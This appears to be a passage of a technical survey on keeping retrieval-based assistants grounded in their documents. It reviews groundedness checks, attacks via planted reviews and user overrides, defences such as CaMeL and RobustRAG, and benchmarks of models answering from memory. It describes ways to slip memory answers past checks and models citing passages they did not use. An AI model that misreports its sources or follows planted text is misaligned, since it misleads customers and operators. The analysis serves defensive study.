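To train the model, the team needed examples in which a document almost supported a claim. They split human-written claims into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when read together, and then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving one sentence out produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. At the shop, the two sentences might be "Footwear follows our standard returns rule" and "The standard returns period is 30 days". Without the second, the page still covers shoe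 returns but doesn't support "30 days".

*MiniCheck* reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a check accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. The best version, a small model, scored 74.7% across ten datasets, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, and cost $0.24 to run on the whole test set, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Its accuracy varied widely between datasets, with 85.2% on one set of long answers to general questions but only 59.0% on answers to questions written by experts.

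The team also tested dividing sentences further, into single facts. GPT-4's score rose by 0.3 points and the small model's fell by 1.4, while the cost of checking went up two to four times. Dividing sentences can still be useful because it shows which part failed. A program could then delete the visitor statistics and keep the name of the designer.

Operators can buy a grounding check instead of building one. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documents a service that compares a reply with the sources the operator supplies. A fast mode returns only a verdict, and a slower one explains which parts of the reply lack support. Microsoft supports the service only for English. Amazon and Google sell similar checks.

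Microsoft's service can also rewrite an unsupported answer, a feature still in preview. In one of Microsoft's examples, a reply gives an interest rate of 5%, the source gives 4.5%, and the service changes the reply to match. It could similarly change "14 days" to "30 days" for the shoes. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports Microsoft's caution that the tool brings replies closer to the documents but doesn't guarantee that they are right. A correction could introduce an error for clearance goods, because the only return period in the passages is 30 days. The service could change an unsupported "14 days" to a false "30 days" that looks as if it came from the page.

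### What the check should compare

The check must compare each claim with the retrieved passages alone:

support(c, D_k), and not support(c, i + D_k + q)

The difference matters because the attacker's message is part of q. Suppose a customer mistakenly mentions her "14-day return period", the assistant tells her that she has 14 days, and the shop's software gives the check the entire prompt as the source. The check will find "14-day" in the prompt and pass the answer, even though the phrase came from the customer. Microsoft's service has separate fields for the question and the sources, but the operator still has to put only the passages in the sources field.

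The assistant's earlier replies shouldn't count as sources either. If they did, an answer the model gave from memory that passed the check by mistake would count as support for the next one. The software can instead keep the passages retrieved in earlier turns and check follow-up answers against those.

Even so, the check sometimes needs the question to interpret the answer. If a customer asks whether Sundays count towards her 14 days, and the assistant replies "Yes, Sundays count", a check that compares only the reply with a page saying that every day counts would pass it, because the reply never mentions the 14 days. The claim's lack of support is visible only once it is expanded to "Sundays count towards the customer's 14-day return period".

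*MiniCheck* calls this step decontextualisation and found that having GPT-4 do it did not improve results on its benchmark. The paper still considers the step necessary in general, and false premises in questions are a good reason to agree. The question should be used to interpret the answer, but not as evidence that the answer is true.

The planted review is harder to exclude because it is one of the retrieved passages. If it says that returns usually take 14 days, the retrieved text supports "14 days", and the attack is poisoning as well as a bypass. An operator could let the model read reviews but accept only the shop's own pages as evidence. Ordinary code can enforce that distinction if the collection records who wrote each page.

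### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers in a week, and 50 of them are memory answers. The check catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the other 950.

| | Memory answers | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Delivered | 10 | 912 | 922 |

The check works quite well, reducing memory answers from 5% of what customers see to about 1.1%. But 38 of the 78 answers it withholds have nothing wrong with them, so anyone at the shop who reviews the withheld answers may be tempted to loosen the check.

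As the assistant improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers withheld. If only five of the 1,000 answers came from memory, the same check would catch four of them and withhold about 40 good answers, or ten for each answer it correctly caught.

These invented error rates are also optimistic, since they give a balanced accuracy of 88% and *MiniCheck* reports 74.7%. A check with that lower score, and equal rates for the two kinds of error, would catch about 37 of the 50 memory answers and wrongly withhold about 240 others. Newer models probably do better, and a short answer about a return period may be easier to check than the benchmark's sentences, but an operator should measure both error rates on its own questions.

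An attacker can also try again. If each new wording had an independent 20% chance of slipping a memory answer past the check, five wordings would give

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The attempts wouldn't really be independent. A check that compares answers with the returns page and rejects "14 days" will probably reject it every time, whatever the customer typed, which is an advantage over an instruction in the prompt. But an attacker could find a phrasing of the answer that the check wrongly accepts, and then use it repeatedly.

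### Settings that turn general knowledge off

Some products have a setting that appears to enforce grounding. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, it is called "Allow ungrounded responses". When an operator turns it off, the software blocks any response from a turn in which the assistant used no knowledge source or tool, according to Microsoft's *Knowledge sources summary*.

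In Microsoft's example, a user asks about returning online orders, and the assistant retrieves the returns policy and answers that all items, including sale items, can be returned within 30 days. The user then asks whether that applies to sale items. The answer is already in the conversation, so the assistant may reply without searching again. If it does, the software blocks a correct reply.

This setting is enforced in code, but it checks only whether a search took place, not whether the answer used the results. When the woman asks about her shoes, the assistant searches, finds the returns page and may still answer "14 days", and the setting won't block that reply. Microsoft acknowledges that turning the setting off doesn't guarantee that the assistant never uses general knowledge, because the model may combine it with what it retrieves.

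The block would therefore stop an attacker who persuades the assistant to answer without searching, but not one who lets the search go ahead and then overrides the documents.

In a support article, Microsoft describes a customer who had switched general knowledge off and still saw it mixed into answers. Microsoft suggests that the model may not keep its knowledge sources separate, and mostly advises confirming the settings and looking for the kinds of question that cause the problem. Operators who can rely only on a written instruction report similar trouble. On the page for a January 2025 Microsoft event, someone suggested telling a SharePoint assistant not to use general knowledge, and a user who tried it replied that the assistant still did. These are isolated complaints that don't show how often the problem occurs, but they match the limitation in Microsoft's own documentation.

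### Support and origin

A groundedness check measures whether the retrieved text supports an answer, but it can't show where the answer came from. If a model answered "30 days" from memory, the answer would pass because it matches the shop's returns page, and the customer would be no worse off. If the shop later changed the period to 45 days, the check would start to flag the old answer.

So where an answer comes from matters less to the customer than to whoever maintains the assistant, who wants to know before the page changes if the model isn't reading it. One way to check is to change "30" to "37" in a test copy and ask again, much as Longpre and colleagues did with substituted names, but this only covers the questions someone thinks to test.

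A citation doesn't show that a model used the cited passage, because the model can write an answer from memory and attach a suitable passage afterwards. The Hsinchu assistant requires a citation marker for every nontrivial claim and regenerates the reply if one is missing, but an answer written this way would still pass. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in their 2024 paper *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They distinguish a correct citation, which points to a passage that supports the claim, from a faithful one, which points to a passage the model relied on to produce it. They found that citations were often unfaithful. A groundedness check can test whether a citation is correct, but it would pass a correct citation that is unfaithful.

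Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for signs of where an answer came from. Ridder and Schilling trained small classifiers to recognise unsupported sentences from the hidden states of the model that wrote them. They wrote a question about each of a set of facts that appeared on Wikipedia after February 2024, too late for the models to have learned them. They asked each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with an unrelated passage.

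The classifiers were right roughly 60% to 75% of the time, on a test set where guessing would score 50%. On a different dataset, accuracy fell to about chance for a Llama model and to between 55% and 57% for a Mistral model. Separate classifiers for unanswerable questions did much better, reaching 100% for Mistral, but they mainly had to recognise whether the model had said it didn't know. Ridder and Schilling consider the results too weak for the classifiers to be used as the only safeguard.

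The design has a more basic limitation when applied to grounding bypass. Because the facts were newer than the models, any unsupported answer had to be invented. The model that answers "14 days" from memory is instead recalling a familiar fact. Its internal states may look quite different when it recalls a fact than when it makes one up, so a classifier trained on inventions might miss the recalled fact.

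ReDeEP, a detector that Sun and colleagues published in 2024, addresses the problem more directly. It estimates separately how much an answer draws on the retrieved text and how much on the model's parameters. It treats an answer as suspect when the parameters contribute heavily and the attention heads that copy from the text contribute little. The doubt about Jin and colleagues' memory heads and context heads applies here too, since a single head can carry both kinds of information. Both methods also need the model's internal states, which a company that rents access to its model can't see.

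### How the controls do against attackers

Shih and Kang ran 674 adversarial prompts against successive versions of the Hsinchu assistant. Written rules about scope blocked 213 of them. Adding the gate, with its intent router and similarity threshold, raised that to 301, or 45%. The last version also told the model to summarise only from retrieved passages and required the citation markers, and it blocked the same 301. A separate table gives a block rate of 100%, but only for a subset of 301 prompts.

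The step meant to enforce grounding thus stopped no additional attacks, probably because the prompts were mostly attempts to switch the assistant's role, hide instructions in encoded text or extract the system prompt. The assistant's rate of unsupported answers was 2% both with retrieval alone and with all the safeguards, so the experiment provides no evidence that the safeguards made it answer from memory less often.

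Ahmed and colleagues did much better with three layers, applied in this order: message screening, source ranking and reply inspection. Together, the layers cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% and added a median delay of only 61 milliseconds. Reply inspection was the most effective single layer, cutting attack success to 38.6% on its own.

Ahmed and colleagues used most of their 5,080 samples for training and tuning, so the reported rates come from only 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries. The sources they list add up to 2,240 attacks, but their table has 2,840. Many of the attacks are GPT-4o paraphrases of others in the set, so they may be less novel than a real attacker's. The models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or earlier, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

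The false-positive rate is also puzzling, because adding filters would normally block more harmless queries. The whole system wrongly blocked or altered 4.8% of them, compared with 5.1% for the first layer alone and 6.7% for the third. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the second layer letting fewer injections reach the third, but harmless queries contain no injections. The differences amount to one to four queries out of 224, so they may be noise.

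The third layer tests whether the reply resembles the system prompt, contains words associated with jailbreaks, acknowledges an injected instruction, includes harmful content or strays too far from the assistant's usual manner. A documents-only shop also needs claims compared with the retrieved passages, and none of these tests does that. A polite "You have 14 days to return your shoes" would pass them all, even if no passage supported it.

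Of the 32 attacks that got through, eight used retrieved text that hinted at a change of behaviour without ordering one. One kind was an FAQ entry that ended with a remark suggesting a different style of reply. A review that only states that the returns page is out of date would work similarly. A groundedness check would be a natural fourth layer, because it evaluates the answer regardless of how the attacker obtained it.

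CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, enforces a stricter separation. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted documents but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the operator's policies. A planted review can't make such an assistant send an email or issue a refund, because the review's text never determines which actions the program takes.

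In a grounded assistant, though, the attacker targets the answer itself. The program for the shoe question might be "find the returns passages, extract the number of days, show it to the customer". If the review leads the second model to extract 14 instead of 30, every step still runs as planned. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL isn't meant to prevent this kind of attack, and give the example of an injected instruction that makes an assistant misreport the content of an email. CaMeL also doesn't protect against an override that the user types, because it trusts the user's request.

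Tracking where data came from doesn't reveal that the model answered from memory either. The interpreter can record that the second model read the returns page and the review before it produced "14". It can't record whether the number came from the page or from the model's parameters, because the two look the same from the outside. The shop would still need to compare "14 days" with the returns page before showing it to the customer.

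## The view that model memory should remain as a check on documents

Suppose the shop's care page has a typing error and gives the washing temperature for wool jumpers as 90°C instead of 30°C. Almost any language model has learned that this would ruin them. But a model that keeps strictly to its documents will repeat the 90°C figure, and a groundedness check will pass the answer because it matches the page.

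People who hold this view think that relying only on retrieved documents wastes what the model learned in training. Retrieved text can be wrong, out of date or planted, and a model can't detect this unless it compares the text with something else. They want an assistant that weighs its memory against the retrieved text and tells the reader which one it used.

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 1,000 questions from four datasets, with and without ten web passages retrieved for each question through Google Search. On 19.2% of the questions, only one of the two answers was right, and in 47.4% of those cases it was the answer from memory. Retrieval therefore corrected about 10% of all the answers and spoiled about 9%, so overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from 54.5% to 55.5%. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have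 raised accuracy to almost 65%.

### Drawing out what the model knows

Wang and colleagues' method, Astute RAG, tries to make that choice with prompts alone, so it also works on a rented model. The model first sees only the question and writes what it remembers as a short passage. It may write nothing if it has no reliable information. With a limit of one passage per question, it wrote an average of 0.69 passages, so it wrote nothing for about three in ten questions.

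The software then combines the model's passages with the retrieved ones and labels each with its source. The model groups the passages that agree, notes where the groups conflict, and drops irrelevant passages. It can repeat this step to refine the groups.

Finally, the model writes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable one based on where the passages came from, how many agree and how thorough they are. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) also lists the model's own confidence as a criterion.

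The comparison can correct memory as well as documents. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and the model correctly chose Lee.

Astute RAG raised accuracy to 61.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 53.7% to 59.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Claude's answers from memory and from retrieved documents conflicted, Astute RAG chose the right one about 80% of the time. With the much smaller Mistral-Nemo, it scored 51.3%, barely above the 51.2% scored by a simpler method that switches between retrieval and memory. Ye and colleagues later reported that their conflict detector, TCR, beat Astute RAG by 3.6 points on Natural Questions.

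If the shop's assistant used this method and retrieved both the real returns page and the fake one, it would have three groups: 30 days from the real page, 90 from the fake one and 14 from memory. Memory supports neither page, so the model would have to decide by how many passages agree and how thorough they look. An attacker can influence both by planting more and longer pages.

### Training a model to keep its own answer

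Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), changes the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely. Each answer gets a reward R for being correct, and its advantage is

A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

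where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Training has three branches. In the parametric branch, the model reads only the question, and training rewards correct answers from memory. In the contextual branch, the model also reads the passages and generates new answers. The robust branch scores the parametric branch's answers as replies to the prompt that includes the passages. If an answer from memory was right, training makes the model more likely to give it even when the prompt contains a misleading passage.

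The robust branch matters most when every answer based on the passages is wrong. Suppose a passage wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model gives four answers with the passage, all "Sydney", and four without it, all "Canberra". If training compared only the four "Sydney" answers, each would have an advantage of zero, because they all scored the same, and the model would learn nothing. Knowledgeable-R1 compares all eight. The mean and standard deviation of their scores are both 0.5, so "Canberra" gets an advantage of about +1 and "Sydney" about −1.

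Useful passages would normally push the model back towards relying on context. To prevent this, Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies negative advantages in the robust branch by a number β between 0.01 and 1. On ConFiQA, the benchmark of deliberately false passages, β settled at 0.01 within eight training steps. At that value, the robust branch hardly penalises a wrong answer from memory, even when the passage is right. The contextual branch would still reward "30 days" for the shoes, but the robust branch would do little to discourage "14 days".

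The experiments compared Knowledgeable-R1 with prompting, Astute RAG, a decoding method, ordinary fine-tuning, and GRPO, which is the same kind of reinforcement learning but with only the contextual branch. The table gives exact-match accuracy on ConFiQA for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | True passages, one step | True passages, several steps | False passages, one step | False passages, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
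| Question only | 31.7% | 27.7% | 32.3% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval prompt | 74.4% | 65.7% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Astute RAG | 77.6% | 65.5% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 74.7% | 72.0% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
| GRPO with passages | 80.0% | 77.6% | 26.0% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9% | 75.1% | 29.4% | 43.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 resisted false passages better than the other trained methods, and it lost little when the passages were true. But on one-step questions with false passages, it did slightly worse than the untrained model with no passages. The paper's headline gain over GRPO, 22.89 points, covers only questions that Qwen could already answer from memory. Across all the questions with false passages, the average gain was about 12.7 points. When the passages contradicted each other, Knowledgeable-R1 beat GRPO by one point on Qwen and lost to it by about three on Llama 3.1 8B.

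Astute RAG did slightly worse than an ordinary prompt when the passages were false. This may be because Qwen2.5-7B is small, and Wang and colleagues had warned that Astute RAG depends on models that reason and follow instructions well. Another possible reason is that the false passages agreed with each other and outnumbered the model's own.

### Checking the passages against each other

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which checks for planted text with little reliance on the model's memory. Xiang and colleagues assume that the model's own knowledge is unavailable or unreliable, because retrieval would otherwise be unnecessary.

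The method asks the model the same question once for each passage, so a planted passage can affect only one of the replies. The software extracts the keywords from each reply, counts how many replies contain each one, and discards the rare ones. With the settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least

μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

replies, where n is the number of replies that gave an answer instead of "I don't know". The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords.

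Suppose ten passages concern the world's highest mountain, and a planted one names Mount Fuji. If seven replies give an answer, the threshold μ is 1.4, so a keyword must appear in at least two replies to be kept. "Everest" appears in six and is kept, while "Fuji" appears in only one and is dropped.

RobustRAG can also guarantee correct answers to some test questions when an attacker controls one of the ten passages. For a question with a known answer, an algorithm works out every final reply the attacker could cause by writing anything in that passage. If all the replies are correct, the question counts as certified. With Mistral 7B, RobustRAG answered 71% of one set of news questions correctly without an attack and certified 38%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 61% and 26%. Each set had only 100 questions.

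The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, but its scope is narrow. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't certify a live reply to a customer. It assumes that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages, and it certifies nothing when the attacker controls five of the ten. It also doesn't cover an override typed by the customer.

It would not help the shop much, because the shop probably states each rule on only one page. If the real returns page and the fake one are the only passages that give a number, then n is 2 and μ is 0.4, so both "30 days" and "90 days" are kept.

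A second version of RobustRAG, for longer answers, does use memory. It adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages, and when the totals for the top two tokens are too close, it uses the token that the model would have produced with no passages. A planted passage can sometimes bring the totals close enough to trigger this fallback. RobustRAG's guarantee allows for that as long as the final answer is still good, but in a documents-only assistant the fallback would be a grounding bypass.

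### Losing the bright line

Under the documents-only instruction, anyone who compares "14 days" with the returns page can see that something has gone wrong. If the assistant may overrule the page, the same reply could be a successful attack or a legitimate judgement that the page is out of date, so a groundedness check can no longer treat lack of support as a fault. Attacks also become easier, because a planted review that says the returns page is obsolete gives the model a reason to overrule it.

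Models may not need encouragement to rely on their own knowledge. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) estimated how much a model's own knowledge, a user's claim and a document's claim each affected its chance of answering correctly. The model's own knowledge accounted for 44.3% of the influence on average, and 77.1% in the GPT-4o family. However, the tests included common-sense and mathematics questions, where a model's own knowledge is more useful than it is for questions about a shop's returns policy.

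Memory adds nothing useful for private or recent facts. The 14-day return period in the model's memory comes from other shops. Astute RAG lets a model write nothing when it lacks reliable knowledge, but a model that has learned the usual return period may well treat that as reliable knowledge.

Defenders of the view can reply that the assistant should use memory only for public facts and label what comes from it. For the jumper, it might say that the care page gives 90°C, then add that wool usually shrinks in water that hot, noting that this comes from general knowledge and not the shop's documents. It would add nothing from memory about the shop's own terms. Ye and colleagues describe existing methods that show a separate answer from each source and let the user choose.

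Labelling claims that come from memory would restore much of the clarity of a strict grounding rule, since a check could require document support for every unlabelled claim. But it works only if the labels are accurate, and it doesn't help when a model presents a remembered "14 days" as the shop's rule.

### Whether models label their sources accurately

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open models simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. In most conditions, the answer and the reported source both matched what the team expected in 92% to 100% of runs. The exception was one small model given irrelevant facts, which matched in 81% to 82% of runs and fell short mainly by refusing to answer.

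The team also tested what the report depends on. In the main experiment, removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report. But when they took the stored internal state for the question and answer from one run and put it into another with exactly the same words, the report always changed to match the first run. So something left over from producing the answer determined the report, and the models weren't just rereading the document and guessing.

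That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reports are accurate. If a document says that the capital of France is Paris, a model that answers "Paris" could have taken the answer from the document or from memory, and the team expected it to name the document. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the internal state reflects the model's use of the document or only the presence of a supporting document. They also didn't test whether an attacker's text could change the report.

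Citations are a more familiar kind of label, and the evidence suggests they are less reliable. Wallat and colleagues found that models had post-rationalised up to 57% of their citations. Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeated the test with a control for citations the model would have made anyway. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, then asked again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the actor who played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still in the prompt.

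The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions and 14.8% on another Wikipedia-based dataset, but only 2.9% on a dataset drawn from the web. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall than the model they were built from. Knowledgeable-R1's training also rewards only correct answers, so there is little reason to expect it to produce honest labels.

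An operator with access to the model's internal states could label answers by source without asking the model. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on examples where only one source was available. In Wikipedia passages, they removed names the model already knew, so that it had to recall them, and left in names it didn't know, so that it had to read them. This avoids a weakness of Ridder and Schilling's classifiers, which learned from invented answers rather than recalled ones.

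The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96 and also did well on two other sets of questions. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and the tests included no attempts to fool the classifier.

### Which operators it suits

Checking documents against model memory is best suited to open-domain search, where many pages discuss the same public fact, the model has probably learned it too, and anyone can publish a page that the search might return. Xiang and colleagues cite a case in which Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages. A model's general knowledge of food should be enough to catch that error.

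The argument is much weaker for policies and prices, because the operator's document determines what is true. Brink and colleagues cite the Air Canada case, in which the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days. Many airlines may well have had a similar rule, but Air Canada did not, and it was liable for the misinformation.

Clinical and legal sources are harder to classify because they mix public knowledge with local rules. A hospital's protocol, for example, may deliberately differ from general practice. Memory was the weaker source on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.4% from memory and 58.0% with retrieval, but Astute RAG raised the score to 60.1% by combining the two. Wallat and colleagues point out that documents in these fields are so complex that answers are hard to check, and that misplaced trust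 can do serious harm.

Operators like these could use the model's memory to check documents but not to answer customers. If the memory conflicted with the care page, the software could send the page to staff and withhold the washing temperature until they had checked it. The returns page would also trigger a warning, because it lists 30 days and the model's memory has 14, but staff could confirm the rule once and set the software to ignore that conflict until the page changes.

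## How often the documents-only instruction fails, with and without an attacker

All four views depend on a guess about how often a model answers from memory after its operator has told it to use only the documents. An operator can rely on one sentence in the system prompt if this almost never happens, but needs a better model, a check on the answers, or both if it happens in one answer out of ten. Published rates range from under 1% to more than 25%, depending on the model, how closely the passages match the question, and whether the instruction mentions abstaining.

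### When the passages are irrelevant

An and colleagues ran the simplest test without an attacker. They took 445 questions from Natural Questions and told eleven models to answer using only the documents supplied. In one condition, the documents were five Wikipedia paragraphs that included the answer; in the other, they were five paragraphs picked at random. Random paragraphs hardly ever contain the answer, so a correct reply in the second condition almost certainly came from memory, and a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have scored zero.

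| Model | Correct with useful passages | Refused with useful passages | Correct with random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Medium | 63.6% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.0% | 0.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 66.3% | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 65.4% | 0.7% | 12.3% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 63.6% | 0.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8% | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
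| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 42.5% | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The low scores have different explanations. Gemma rarely answered from memory, but it also refused more than a fifth of the questions that its passages answered, so it seems to refuse too readily in general. Llama-3-8B refused only 1.1% of such questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of any model when given useful passages, so these two could evidently tell useful passages from useless ones.

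In both Llama families, the larger model gave more correct answers from memory than the smaller one, probably because it had memorized more of them.

The prompt may have made the problem look worse than it is. It instructed the models to answer the question and to use only the documents, but it didn't cover cases where the documents lacked the answer. Given five random paragraphs, a model couldn't follow both instructions, and the prompt didn't specify which took priority. The shop's instruction does mention declining. *In RAG We Trust?* tested only one model with irrelevant passages, and that model abstained every time.

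The scoring pulls the other way, because it counts only correct answers. If a model had answered a question about returns with a remembered "14 days" when the true figure was 30, this test would have recorded an ordinary error. Let s be the share of questions that a model answers from memory, and c the share of those answers that are correct. Then

score with random passages = s × c

and the shop wants to know s. An and colleagues didn't measure c, but Cuconasu and colleagues measured something close to it when they asked models Natural Questions with no passages at all. The chat version of Llama 2 7B got 13.1% right, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B got 27.8%.

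If c was the same in both experiments, Llama-2-7B answered from memory on about 66% of the questions with random passages (8.6 divided by 13.1), and Llama-3-8B did so on about 1%. The 66% figure could be far too high, because a model may answer from memory mainly when its answer would be correct. If Llama-2-7B did so only in those cases, s would be 8.6%. The two teams also used different question samples and prompts, and Cuconasu and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models. Still, the calculation shows that a model can score low while often answering from memory, if few of those answers are correct. It also makes Llama-3-8B's result more impressive, since that model could apparently answer more than a quarter of the questions correctly from memory but almost never did.

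### When the passages are related but lack the answer

Random paragraphs are a poor model of what the shop's assistant retrieves. When the customer asks about clearance goods, the retriever finds three passages about returns, which are on the right subject but don't contain the answer.

An and colleagues' main experiment used passages of this kind, retrieving five Wikipedia paragraphs for each of 5,592 harmful questions. For 94.7% of the questions, the paragraphs contained no harmful answer, but Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of those questions, compared with 0.3% of the questions when it had no passages. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma-7B and Zephyr became slightly safer.

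The team read a sample of the unsafe replies and found two explanations. In some replies, the model had misused harmless material. For example, one used a document on countering climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other replies, the model had added knowledge of its own. The team didn't count the replies in each group, so the 7.9% is an upper limit on the share that came from memory.

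In another version of the experiment, the prompt allowed models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents, and the rate of unsafe replies was nearly the same. So for these questions, the documents-only instruction did very little to keep unsafe material out. The models may have ignored the instruction, or most of the unsafe content may have been put together from the documents, so that the instruction didn't apply to it. Without a count of each kind of reply, we can't tell which explanation is right.

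In one experiment, Llama-3-8B almost never answered from memory when the passages were random. In the other, An and colleagues found that it added its own knowledge when the passages were related to a harmful question. Perhaps relevant passages lead the model to start an answer and fill the gaps from memory, whereas it declines to answer when nothing is relevant.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this more directly. They removed the retriever and chose the documents themselves, so every model saw the same ones. They asked each of 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared each reply with a reference answer.

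| Model | No documents | Answer in document | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Each percentage is the share of replies that contained the reference answer. All five models gave that answer at least four times as often with documents on the topic as with random ones, and Ministral gave it about twenty times as often. If the answers in both columns came from memory, the models answer from memory much more often when given related passages than when given irrelevant ones.

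Every prompt that included documents gave the models the same instruction, to answer using only those documents, so the wording of the prompt can't explain the gap. Prompts without documents told the models to use their own knowledge.

Partial answers in the documents are a more serious possibility. Before the experiment, Indira Saravanan and Fraser used GPT-4.1-mini to remove questions that the documents on the same topic contained enough to answer "directly and substantially". But the model that scored the replies accepted one correct item from a longer answer. For example, if a question asks which fabrics shrink in a hot wash and the reference answer lists wool, silk and linen, a document that mentions only wool might not answer the question substantially, but a model could copy "wool" from it and get full credit. Some of the correct answers in the same-topic column may have come from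 the documents in this way.

The related and random documents also differ in length, at least in the one record the paper prints in detail. Its three related documents run to about 34,000 characters and its three random ones to about 8,000. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude from the low scores with random documents that a long prompt isn't enough to make models unsafe. If the other records are similar, the random condition wasn't a very demanding test of prompt length.

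Even so, memory probably accounts for part of the gap. In one example, a model given related documents wrote that they didn't contain the information, then answered the harmful question anyway. When given random documents, it wrote the same thing and stopped. The sufficiency experiments by Joren and colleagues also support this explanation. On harmless questions, models abstained much less often with any passages than with none.

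Testing the shop's assistant with irrelevant passages could make it look more reliable than it is. It might pass that test and still tell the customer "14 days" for clearance goods, because passages about returns make it more likely to answer even when they don't cover clearance goods. An attacker who wants the search to miss the right passage would likewise do better if it returned related passages that lack the answer rather than unrelated ones.

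That example also shows how an answer from memory can pass for an abstention. At the shop, the reply might be "The documents don't mention clearance goods, but returns are usually accepted within 14 days." Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model sort refusals by their cause, and two people checked 100 of its labels. They agreed with the model about 85% of the time, and in nearly all the disagreements they thought the reply wasn't a refusal. One such reply apologised for having no documents on the subject, then gave an informative answer based on "common knowledge". An operator who counts abstentions automatically could easily include replies like these, particularly by searching for phrases such as "the documents don't mention".

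The benchmark is limited evidence about ordinary assistants. Safety training affects every column, so the first column doesn't show how much each model knows. The models are small, and each answered every question once. The team left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Operators would learn much more from a version with harmless questions, documents of equal length and a stricter check for partial answers.

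### Base models, tuned models and the order to abstain

In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues tested an instruction that does mention abstaining. It told models to reply "NO-RES" when no document contained the answer. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions. All the models had seven or eight billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

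In the figures the team quotes, even the tuned models abstained less than half the time. When the single passage lacked the answer, the chat version of Llama 2 7B replied "NO-RES" in 30% of cases and a tuned Mistral model did so in 43%. Models usually abstained less often when given more passages. When the number rose from five to eight, the abstention rate of a tuned Llama 3 8B fell from 45% to 13% on Natural Questions. The base models seldom abstained, and they gave correct answers from memory more often than the tuned models did.

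The team plotted the rate of memory answers without printing the numbers, but their other results give a minimum. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, a search that returned one passage found the answer for 39.15% of questions. The base version of Llama 2 7B answered 55.85% correctly. Even if it got every answerable question right, the remaining 16.7 points must have come from questions whose passage lacked the answer. In general,

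minimum rate = (accuracy − coverage) / (1 − coverage)

where coverage is the share of questions whose passage contained the answer. For this model, the minimum is 16.7 / 60.85, or 27% of the questions it should have declined.

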